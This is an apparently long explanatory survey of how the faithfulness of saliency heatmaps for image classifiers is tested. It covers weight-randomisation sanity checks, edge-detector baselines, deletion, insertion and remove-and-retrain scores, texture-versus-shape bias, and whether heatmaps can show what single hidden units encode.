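An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, so its output cannot be evidence of what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with heatmaps of Inception v3 and found that the heatmaps from several methods looked strikingly similar to it. By SSIM, the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the closest, and they also changed least when the network's weights were randomised.

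They then blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the heatmaps. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as those for the full photograph, so these methods rely mostly on edges.

A map's resemblance to an edge detector's output is weaker evidence against a method than a failed weight test, because the network may rely on edges. If it recognised birds by their outlines, a faithful map would also trace the outline. But the comparison does undermine judging a map by whether it looks sensible. An edge detector picks out a bird's beak and eye, which a person would expect the network to use, so the detector's output can look like a good explanation of the answer "bird".

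### Tasks where both networks should give the same map

The weight test relies on the trained and random networks using different pixels, but on some tasks they may use the same ones. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network that forms a reasonable representation of the image would also respond to the digit, and a faithful method might correctly highlight it for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suspect that ImageNet, where one centred object usually fills the picture, has a milder form of the problem.

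They propose averaging the comparison over several tasks that the same image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,P(t \mid x)$$

S is the heatmap for image x, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained network. The original test is the special case with one natural task. Yona and Greenfeld designed additional tasks for which they knew what the right map should look like, and compared the plain gradient with guided backpropagation.

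In one task, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST digits, chosen at random, and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the intact ones. For intact digits, the guided backpropagation maps of this network clearly differed from those of a random network. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and with either method the map highlighted the object the network had to name.

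The third task placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a group of five classes that included espresso, so the baboon was irrelevant. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and both methods highlighted only the espresso. When the network had random weights, or was trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs, both methods highlighted both pictures.

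These experiments show that a guided backpropagation map can depend on training. They fit the finding that the trained convolutional layers determine what reaches the map, since a network fine-tuned on the pairs can learn to suppress the baboon. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and did not generate a map for a different class, such as "banana", on the same picture, so their results don't show that the method is class-sensitive. The revised test is also easier to pass than the original, because one task with a clear difference is enough. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge this and conclude that such tests may be too weak to tell the existing methods apart.

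Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, draws a narrower conclusion from the same experiments. A failed weight test shows that, for this task and this kind of network, the network's design alone can produce something that looks like an explanation. It doesn't show that the method ignores the weights on every task.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues raise a different objection, which concerns the early stages of the weight test. They write the partly scrambled network as

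$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where φ is the lower part, which is still trained, and g is the upper part, which is now random. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, then no g can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the scrambling. The two maps then have their dark areas in common, which raises their similarity.

They demonstrated this on VGG-16 by keeping everything up to layer 12 and giving the layers above it five different sets of random weights. The LRP maps still marked faces, the outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick, and still left out the lake, the grass and bare skin. A map made for the summed activations of layer 12, without the layers above, had much the same pattern.

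The strength of the activations also carries over. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 and another an activation of 1, and a random layer multiplies each by a weight drawn from the same normal distribution. The stronger unit then contributes more to the result, in absolute terms, with a probability of

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(10) \approx 0.94$$

The pixels that excite a strong unit will therefore usually remain important after the scrambling. The sign of their effect is now random, but a map of absolute values would hardly change because it doesn't show the sign.

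Skip connections have a similar effect. A ResNet block outputs x + F(x), the sum of its input and what its layers compute from it, so randomising the weights in F leaves x intact. Binder and colleagues plotted all 1,000 class scores of a ResNet-34 before and after randomising one layer, and the scores remained clearly correlated. When they randomised a convolution near the end of the network, the heatmap also stayed largely the same, as a faithful heatmap should if the network's output has barely changed.

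These arguments are convincing for partial scrambling, but they don't explain why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed in Inception v3. That network has no skip connections, and by the last stage of scrambling no trained layer was left to preserve anything. The VGG-16 demonstration is also less clear than the reasoning behind it, because it used a version of LRP that amplifies positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Rules of this kind tend to lose the signal from the upper layers anyway, so the maps might have stayed similar even if the network's use of the pixels had changed.

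### Scores that reward noise

A low similarity score can also be misleading. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given window means and no negative covariance, SSIM is expected to be lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise. A method that ignored the network and drew random pixels each time would therefore get an excellent score in the weight test.

Noise can hide a method's insensitivity in less extreme cases. Suppose a map is the sum of a picture of the image's edges, with variance 1, and noise with variance v. The edges are the same for every network, but the noise differs. With equal means, the SSIM between two networks' maps is about 1/(1 + v). The SSIM falls from 1 without noise to 0.1 when v is 9, but the noise doesn't make the map more useful as an explanation. Gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, and Binder and colleagues suggest that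 this is why gradient maps do so well in these tests. They also report that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP score better than the gradient in tests that blur the highlighted pixels and check whether the network's answer changes.

The weight test is therefore mainly useful for identifying unfaithful methods. A faithful method must give different maps for two networks that use different pixels, so an unchanged map is evidence against a method when there is good reason to think the networks use different pixels. A changed map is only weak evidence for a method, because a map of noise would also change. It would be useful to compare two networks trained separately on the same data as well. If their gradient maps differ as much as those of a trained and a random network, the low score in the weight test is not evidence that the maps depend on training.

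SSIM can also err in the other direction, by overstating how similar two maps are. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the weight test to three detectors, networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. When they scrambled the weights of Faster R-CNN, its guided backpropagation maps turned into a checkerboard. SSIM remained fairly high because the maps shared a grid pattern, even though the pattern's centre had shifted.

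They also scored the visible changes out of 7 points on six criteria, such as whether the scrambled network's map looked like the output of an edge detector or changed in texture.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The versions with SmoothGrad got the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the heatmap method. For guided backpropagation, this is partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method has no negative signals to discard there and produces the ordinary gradient map. The scores come from 15 detections judged by eye, and the standard was lenient, since a change on any one criterion was enough to pass. The paper therefore concludes that every method passes, although some captions describe Faster R-CNN as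 failing.

### The tests in 2026

Researchers now use the weight test to check heatmaps in applied work. In *FedXCrop*, Saini, Manikandan and Omana (2026) trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognise 26 crop diseases and 12 kinds of healthy leaf, with 99.4% accuracy on test images. MobileNetV2 has 19 blocks below its classifier, numbered from 0 at the input to 18 at the top. The researchers scrambled the network's weights from the top down and measured the rank correlation between the heatmaps from before and after scrambling for 40 pictures of apple leaves.

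| Part of the network scrambled | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| classifier and block 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| down to block 14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| down to block 10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| down to block 6 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned. The high correlations in the first two rows do show that the map hardly depends on the classifier. But the map seems to depend mainly on the features that blocks 14 to 17 detect, because the correlation drops sharply when those blocks lose their weights. If image structure alone determined the map, the correlation would have stayed high in the last row too, instead of falling to 0.26.

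The early rows also favour Grad-CAM, because randomising the classifier immediately changes Grad-CAM's weights for the maps from block 18. The SmoothGrad maps in this study averaged absolute gradients, so they can't show a change of sign. Without a baseline for unrelated maps of leaves, it is hard to tell whether a correlation of 0.2 comes from some remaining learned structure or only from the leaves being in the middle of the picture.

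The result still affected how Saini and colleagues interpreted their other measurements. The brightest pixel in the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in 62% of images, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. Diseased spots stand out in colour and texture, so a method that responds to contrast would find them whether or not the classifier used them. Saini and colleagues therefore advise against showing SmoothGrad maps to farmers as evidence of what the network has learned.

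*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and finds that some maps keep their structure even when every layer is random. On ViT-B/16, the version of LRP that doubles positive contributions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with its original map, the highest of all the methods tested. On VGG-16, the basic LRP rule with a small stabilising constant kept a correlation of 0.34. The problem therefore extends beyond convolutional networks and guided backpropagation.

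The paper also proposes a different version of the weight test, which compares the calculation behind the map instead of the map itself. It treats the backward pass as a set of paths from the output to the pixels, each with a probability that depends on the weights and activations along the way. For two networks with path distributions Π_A and Π_B, it computes the Hellinger distance

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

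where ζ runs over all paths. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. Suppose two paths lead to the same pixel through different hidden units. One network uses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other with 0.1 and 0.9. The distance is then √(1 − 0.6), or 0.63, but both maps give the pixel the same total of 1.

In the experiments, the distance rose as soon as the top layer was randomised, then levelled off near its value for fully random networks. Across images, it was only weakly correlated with the similarity of the maps (absolute correlation at most 0.19). Two maps can therefore look alike even when the method computed them along quite different paths.

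This locates the failure more precisely, but it doesn't make the maps more trustworthy. The gradient and LRP are both computed from the network's weights, so their paths are almost certain to change when the weights do. The information is lost when the method adds up all the paths that end at the same pixel, and the heatmap shows only those sums.

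## Whether highlighted contours carry the evidence the network uses

A method that draws outlines even for random networks may still give a correct map for a trained network that recognises objects by their outlines. Suppose one network recognises zebras by their silhouette and another by their stripes. A method that traces the silhouette of anything in the picture gives the same map for both. That map is correct only for the first network, and a reader who has only the map can't tell which network is which. A researcher can find out by erasing the silhouette and keeping the stripes, or doing the reverse, and seeing which change stops the network from recognising the zebra.

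The same kind of experiment can compare a heatmap with an edge detector. If erasing the heatmap's top pixels harms the network's prediction no more than erasing the strongest edges, the heatmap may be correct, but an edge detector could have found equally important pixels without using the network. A random ranking is a useful second control, because erasing enough pixels in any order eventually makes an image unrecognizable.

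### Deleting and inserting pixels

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two most common tests of this kind. The deletion test ranks the pixels by their heatmap scores, sets the highest-ranked batch to zero and records the probability that the network gives the class. It repeats this with each following batch until the image is blank. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the probability starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed, the area is about 0.21. If it drops to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 instead, the area is about 0.51. A smaller area is better, since it means that the probability fell soon after the highlighted pixels were removed.

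The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, beginning with the highest-ranked. Here a large area under the class-probability curve is better, because it means the network recognised the class from a few highlighted pixels.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.123 and an insertion area of 0.677. RISE, which averages many random masks, weighting each by the class probability the network gives the masked image, did better on both, with a lower deletion area of 0.108 and a higher insertion area of 0.727. The comparison included neither a random ranking nor an edge detector, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them improves on either baseline. The areas also depend on the network. Grad-CAM's deletion area was better for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50, but its insertion area was worse.

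These tests are still the standard in 2026. Gu and colleagues argue that researchers should test a heatmap's faithfulness by intervening on the image rather than rely on its plausibility. Their region search optimises nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures, so a good insertion score partly reflects that optimisation, including any gains from quirks in how the network handles masked images.

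### What unnatural images do to the score

If a third of a photograph's pixels are blacked out, a network may misclassify it because evidence is missing or because the training set contained no images like it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

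Deleting pixels can also create evidence for another class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas, which a classifier may take for a balloon. They start the insertion test from a blurred image because inserted pixels create fewer sharp borders against a blurred background. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

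How deleted pixels are filled in matters especially for contours. Painting every pixel along a dog's outline in one flat colour produces a line drawing of the dog, so the shape may be as easy to recognise as before. A fairer test would continue the background across the outline or blend the two sides.

The choice of test also affects which maps do well. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because the first deletions leave the image close to a real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image. It also finds that insertion favours maps with widely spread scores, since these add secondary evidence from all over the picture. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

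Even a single test can rank heatmap methods differently from one image to the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) measured how consistent the rankings were across images for a set of methods that included an edge detector. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The highest value for any version of the deletion-type scores was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

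### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem of unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image with the original network.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
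4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

If the ranking is good, blanking the highest-ranked pixels should make accuracy fall quickly, because the new network was trained on images with blank pixels and fails only if useful information is missing. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and blanks the rest. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when each test leaves a tenth of the pixels.

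| Ranking | Lowest-ranked tenth left | Highest-ranked tenth left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

VarGrad computes gradient maps for 15 noisy copies of an image and takes the variance at each pixel. It was one of only two methods that clearly beat a random ranking of pixels. Removing the 90% of pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing the strongest edges or removing pixels at random.

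Part of this failure comes from the sign of the scores. The rankings for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation run from the most positive score to the most negative, so the last tenth consists of strongly negative pixels, to which the network may be very sensitive. Squaring the scores before ranking moves those pixels to the top. This improved guided backpropagation by about 8 points at 90% removal, and all three methods then did slightly better than random.

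In the edge detector's row, a network learned as much from the flattest tenth of the pixels as from the tenth with the strongest edges. This is weak evidence that edges don't matter, because the positions of the blank pixels also carry information. If an algorithm blanks the edges of every image, a retrained network can learn to infer the shape from the gaps. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a classifier trained on masked images can learn to use masked-out evidence in this way.

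VarGrad's row shows another bias. Its lowest tenth is almost useless, but its highest tenth is also worse than a random tenth. Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad tends to remove whole objects, which would explain both numbers. Removing a solid patch hides everything inside it, but a network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that on CIFAR-10, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels were gone with guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients, while Grad-CAM's smooth maps scored much better. Smoothing another method's maps brought its score level with Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A thin contour map is therefore at a disadvantage in ROAR even if it is right.

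### Whose evidence retraining measures

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the heatmap describes. A small example shows why that matters. Suppose three inputs share the same noise η, the class depends on whether z is positive, and

$$x_1 = 2z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

The original network computes x₁ − x₃, which is 2z, so it classifies perfectly. Setting x₃ to zero leaves 2z + η, and the network makes mistakes. A network retrained without x₃ can compute x₁ − x₂, which is z, and still classify perfectly. Under ROAR, x₃ would therefore count as unimportant, although the original network depended on it.

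Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data in which all 16 inputs shared some noise but only 4 carried information about the class. They removed the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative inputs. They count this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the aim is to find which inputs carry information about the class. But a linear model trained on all 16 inputs would normally use the uninformative ones to cancel the noise, so the quick fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected this model's reliance on them.

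Using real images, Phang and colleagues trained one network to produce masks for a fixed ResNet-50 and another to produce masks that worked against a pool of classifiers. They warn that the pool-trained masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier, because they mark whatever any classifier could use. In ROAR, the pool-trained masks scored better than the ResNet-50 masks. Accuracy fell steeply for both as more pixels were removed, but Phang and colleagues describe no random or edge-detector control for this test.

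Deletion tests the network that the map is meant to explain, but on altered images unlike those it was trained on. ROAR avoids this mismatch by retraining on altered images, which means it tests a different network. Doing well on both tests against good controls is much stronger evidence for a map than doing well on only one.

### Two classifiers with opposite results

Two papers show how much a deletion score depends on the images. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a similar network to recognise diseased and healthy radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. Both teams tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately, on 200 images, with a random ranking as the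 control. The ranges in the table cover both methods.

| | Hand signs | Plant disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area, heatmaps (lower is better) | 0.081–0.110 | 0.340–0.356 |
| Deletion area, random order | 0.211 | 0.225 |
| Insertion area, heatmaps (higher is better) | 0.774–0.888 | 0.925–0.932 |
| Insertion area, random order | 0.605 | 0.902 |

For the hand signs, the network stopped recognizing the class far sooner when pixels were deleted in Grad-CAM's order than when they were deleted at random. For the plants, random deletion harmed recognition more than deletion in either map's order. Mandal and colleagues attribute this difference to how the evidence is distributed. A leaf fills most of the frame and its diseased texture covers much of the surface, so deleting one compact region leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. A signing hand occupies a small part of the picture, and there is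 little evidence outside it.

This plausibly explains why the plant maps did badly, but the random control may also have been unusually destructive. Random deletion scatters specks over the whole leaf, which resembles noise. In a separate test, the plant network's accuracy stayed above 90% through the fourth of five levels of blur, but added noise reduced it to 67% at the third level and 20% at the fifth.

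The size of this effect depends on what replaced the deleted pixels. Both papers mention a blurred baseline, but deletion can't have used the same blurred image as insertion. If it had, then with a random order the two tests would pass through the same mixtures of sharp and blurred pixels in opposite directions, and their areas would be almost equal, but the plant network's areas were 0.225 and 0.902. Deletion probably used a constant colour, as in the original test, and specks of a constant colour disturb an image much more than specks of blur.

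Mandal and colleagues consider insertion more informative for the plants because both maps beat the random order there, though only by 0.02 to 0.03. The random order already scores 0.902 out of 1, presumably because the network recognises many of the leaves while they are still mostly blurred.

Neither paper used an edge detector as a control in these tests, and the maps are too coarse to separate a contour from what lies inside it. Each cell of the hand-sign maps covers 16 × 16 pixels, which Ahmed and Syfullah acknowledge is too large to resolve the borders of individual fingers. Their result supports the claim that the network uses the hand and not the background. A random order is also a weak baseline for a compact map, and a blob of the same size at the centre of the image would be a stronger one.

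### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence about which cues these networks use comes from pictures in which the shape and texture belong to different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made such pictures with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

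Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced the original textures with those of randomly chosen paintings. Texture no longer predicted the class, and this network classified by shape about 81% of the time. The convolutional design therefore does not force a network to favor texture over shape.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) traced much of networks' preference for texture over shape to how researchers prepare the training images. Aggressive random cropping strengthened the preference. Networks trained with gentler cropping and added blur, noise and colour changes classified by shape most of the time. Hermann and colleagues could also recover an object's shape from the hidden layers of networks that classified by texture, so a network may represent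 an outline that hardly affects its output.

Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that a forced choice between two cues shows which one the network follows when they conflict, but not how much it relies on each in an ordinary photograph. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured the loss of accuracy. By this measure, the networks relied mostly on local shape, such as the form of a small part, and newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance. The two findings are compatible, because a network can rely heavily on the shape of small parts and still follow the texture when someone replaces the whole object's texture.

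Neither finding supports a map that traces every outline. If the network relies on local shape, some stretches of contour matter a great deal and others hardly at all, and a faithful map has to distinguish them. If it relies on texture, an outline map highlights the wrong place. In a round patch of fur with a radius of 50 pixels, for example, a line 3 pixels wide along the inside of the border covers about 12% of the patch. The map would leave the other 88% dark, and someone who trusted it would conclude that the network needs the animal's silhouette.

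An edge detector alone can't separate these cases, because fur and stripes also consist of small edges, but the conflict pictures can. If a network classifies the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, its map should cover the skin, and a method that highlights only the cat's outline has failed. The two versions of ResNet-50 allow a more direct comparison, since they have the same design but usually rely on different cues. When one classifies a picture as an elephant and the other classifies it as a cat, a faithful method should produce different maps for the two classifications. Erasing the skin or the outline would show whether each map is right.

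## Whether a heatmap can show what a hidden unit encodes

Erasing the pixels a heatmap marks can show whether a class score depends on them. Researchers expect more from a heatmap for a hidden unit, because they use it to work out what the unit responds to in general. A simple first test is to compare the heatmaps for two units on the same photograph. If the maps are the same, they show little about either unit.

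### Changing the unit and keeping the picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran this test on AlexNet in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They treat each backward method as a reversed network with two inputs. The first is the starting signal, which selects the unit. The second records which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window and which ReLUs were active during the forward pass. They call this second input the bottleneck information because it contains much less information than the full activations.

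"Salient Deconvolutional Networks" compared three starting signals for a picture of a house, keeping the recorded information fixed. The signals were the most active unit, another unit picked at random from those that gave a non-blank map, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The comparison was run for the last pooling layer and for the class scores, using DeconvNet, the gradient map and DeSaliNet, a hybrid of the two that treats ReLUs the way guided backpropagation does.

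The pictures barely differed, particularly those for the class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the recorded information largely determines the picture, so these methods are a poor way to characterise single units, especially deep ones.

Researchers tend to apply these methods to the images that activate a unit most, which hides the problem. For a unit that responds to dogs, they use photographs of dogs, and the maps then show dogs because the photographs do. The DeconvNet pictures in which Zeiler and Fergus found grass would be stronger evidence of what the unit encodes if another unit's maps for the same nine photographs did not show grass.

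Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the pictures by eye, which matters most for the gradient. Nie and colleagues measured large distances between gradient maps for different classes, and Sixt and colleagues found that the gradient retains information about which class was chosen. The maps could still look alike, because two speckled maps can be bright in the same part of a photograph and differ at nearly every pixel within it. For example, if two maps multiply the same bright blob by independent random signs, their correlation is about zero, but a reader sees two similar blobs. The gradient's information about the unit may therefore lie in fine detail that a person can't interpret.

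### What determines the picture instead

Mahendran and Vedaldi made maps of a trilobite photograph with eight combinations of reversal rules to find out which part of the recorded information matters. The trilobite's edges appeared only when the method also removed negative values from the backward signal. Using the record of active ReLUs made the edges much sharper. Returning signals to the position of the maximum in each pooling window, instead of to the window's centre, helped only slightly.

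They also trained networks to reconstruct the image from the network's output and different parts of the record. Using both the pooling positions and the ReLU record gave a reconstruction error 15% lower than using the pooling positions alone and 46% lower than using the ReLU record alone. The pooling positions contain more information about the image than the ReLU record does, even though they contribute less to the sharpness of the maps. A trained network can learn to use information that a fixed reversal rule doesn't use.

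The record of where units were active is enough to produce a drawing of the photograph, even though neither part of it includes how strongly any unit responded. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a known property of the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. If one keeps the position of each wave (its phase) and randomises its strength, the edges in the image remain visible. For random networks, the image-recovery theorem of Nie and colleagues gives a mathematical reason why the record is enough.

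Some maps for the last pooling layer look more specific, with one small bright region. Mahendran and Vedaldi found a region of similar extent when they randomised the filter weights, so it comes from the unit's receptive field rather than from anything the unit learned. Brightening the faint pixels showed that the whole receptive field was much larger than the bright region and fainter at its sides.

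The maps do contain useful information about the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to outline the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Outlines from AlexNet's gradient maps had an average overlap score of 57% with outlines drawn by people. DeconvNet's maps scored 48%, and a fixed blob used in place of a map scored 46%. Fewer than half of the object categories were among the classes the network had learned, so the gradient seems to highlight whatever foreground object the network has detected, whichever unit the researcher selects.

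These results apply to methods that send a signal backwards under fixed rules. Occlusion instead measures the chosen unit directly. If covering a wheel lowers one unit's activation and leaves another's unchanged, the two units' occlusion maps must differ at the wheel.

### The limit of a perfect map

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap is limited because it describes one image, while a unit's selectivity concerns all images. For example, if a unit adds the outputs of a cat detector and a car detector, photographs of cats alone can't reveal that it also responds to cars. Occlusion doesn't help, because covering part of a cat normally leaves the car detector at zero. A single photograph of a car would distinguish this unit from a pure cat detector without a heatmap, because only the mixed unit would respond.

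For the GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cats and cars, a faithful heatmap marks the cat in one photograph and the car in another, and neither map shows that the unit also responds to the other class. A single map could show both triggers only if the photograph contained both, as with a cat on a car bonnet, and a researcher would have to think to look for such a photograph.

Looking at more images helps, but a small set can still miss something that excites the unit. If a tenth of the images that excite a unit show cars, nine of them picked at random will include no car 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Picking the nine images that excite the unit most is even riskier, because they may include no cars at all if cars excite it slightly less than cats do.

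A heatmap also shows which part of an image affected a unit's response, but not which property of that part was responsible. If the map highlights a cat's face, the unit could be responding to fur, whiskers, two round shapes side by side or a particular shade of orange. These properties occupy the same pixels, so a sharper map would not always separate them.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) show a harder version of this problem. They studied unit 379 in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1, which responds to curves at one orientation. For each position in the layer below, they multiplied every unit's activation by its gradient and added up the positive and negative products separately. In some photographs, one region excited the curve unit and another inhibited it, which is easy to interpret. In others, a single region did both, because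 units at the same position in the layer below had opposite effects. If the products at one position are 5, 1 and −6, a map that adds them shows nothing there. Separate maps show 6 for excitation and 6 for inhibition, but they don't show which features of the region excited the unit and which inhibited it.

Hamblin and colleagues synthesised one image for the lower units that excited a curve unit and another for the lower units that inhibited it. Their results give some support for using lower units instead of pixels. When they traced class scores back to most intermediate layers, the summed contributions correlated almost perfectly with the scores, but the correlation fell sharply when they traced the scores back to the pixels. However, they warn that superposition can produce the same mixture of excitation and inhibition in images that contain nothing relevant to the unit.

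### Following relevance through one unit

Concept relevance propagation is a more systematic attempt to make maps that describe single units. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) observe that an ordinary LRP map blends the maps of all the units in the layers above, which hides each unit's contribution. Their method runs LRP from a class score down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but one unit in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. They then read the resulting map beside example images for the same unit.

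The maps below show what this adds. They come from applying the basic LRP rule to the two-pixel network used earlier to compare heatmap methods, with the image (1, 2).

| Relevance passes through | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| both hidden units | (1, 0) | (3, −2) |
| h₁ only | (1, 2) | (3, 6) |
| h₂ only | (0, −2) | (0, −8) |

The ordinary map for A gives the second pixel a score of zero, but the separate maps show that this pixel contributes 2 through one unit and −2 through the other. They also show that h₁ matters three times as much for B as for A.

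The two maps for h₁ have the same shape because h₁ has only one value, which the class scales. A convolutional unit has a value at every position, so different classes can give more relevance to different positions. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses this in a network that takes DNA sequences as input. It computes a map of one unit for every cell type on the same sequences, to compare which bases contribute to each prediction through that unit.

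Concept relevance propagation shows which pixels a unit's activation came from and, in part, how the network uses the unit, but only for one image at a time. A map for a cat photograph can't show that the unit also responds to cars, so the example images are needed to find any second trigger. The method also has LRP's weaknesses. If the layers below the unit use a rule that passes back only positive contributions, maps for different units can look alike for the same reason that maps for different classes do. Computing the map for a different unit on the same photograph would be a useful control here too.

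### A unit that researchers studied for months

The best case for a claim about what a single unit encodes comes from a 2020 study of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, which include unit 379. The researchers claimed that these units respond to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies them, that they respond to many kinds of curve, and that they have no other significant function. The researchers tested each claim in several ways.

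Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks, so the unit might seem to detect clocks. To check, the researchers calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed to unit 379 by multiplying its activation by its weight. The images they synthesised from these contributions showed a curved outline.

One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing orientation and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The images covered the unit's whole range of activations, and the categories separated well along that range. But the unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each activation level by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity.

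That leaves 45% for other images, which is a lot for a unit with no second function. The researchers attribute much of it to labelling errors, because images synthesised from the contributions showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. This argument may be partly circular. The lower units that excite a curve detector probably respond to pieces of curves, so an image synthesised from them might show a curve even when the photograph has none.

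The drawn images provide independent evidence of what a unit encodes. The researchers drew curves that varied in orientation and radius, and some excited a curve detector up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. Angles made of two straight lines excited the units less, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. Varying the drawings in this way tests which property matters, which a heatmap can't do. The drawings also exposed a weakness in the detector, because barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes altered its activation by several standard deviations.

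Drawings can be misleading when viewed without photographs. In the drawings, a unit in the next layer, mixed4a, seems to respond to upward curves and, confusingly, to curves at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side.

The researchers expected the work on curve detectors to take a week, but it took months. Curves are also unusually convenient to study, because an angle and a radius describe most of what matters about them, while more complex objects such as butterflies vary in too many ways for two numbers to describe.

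### What people can read from synthesised images

Activation maximisation avoids the problem that Mahendran and Vedaldi found. It usually starts from random noise, so no photograph determines which ReLUs are active, and the set of active ReLUs changes as the image develops. But people still have to recognise something in the final image.

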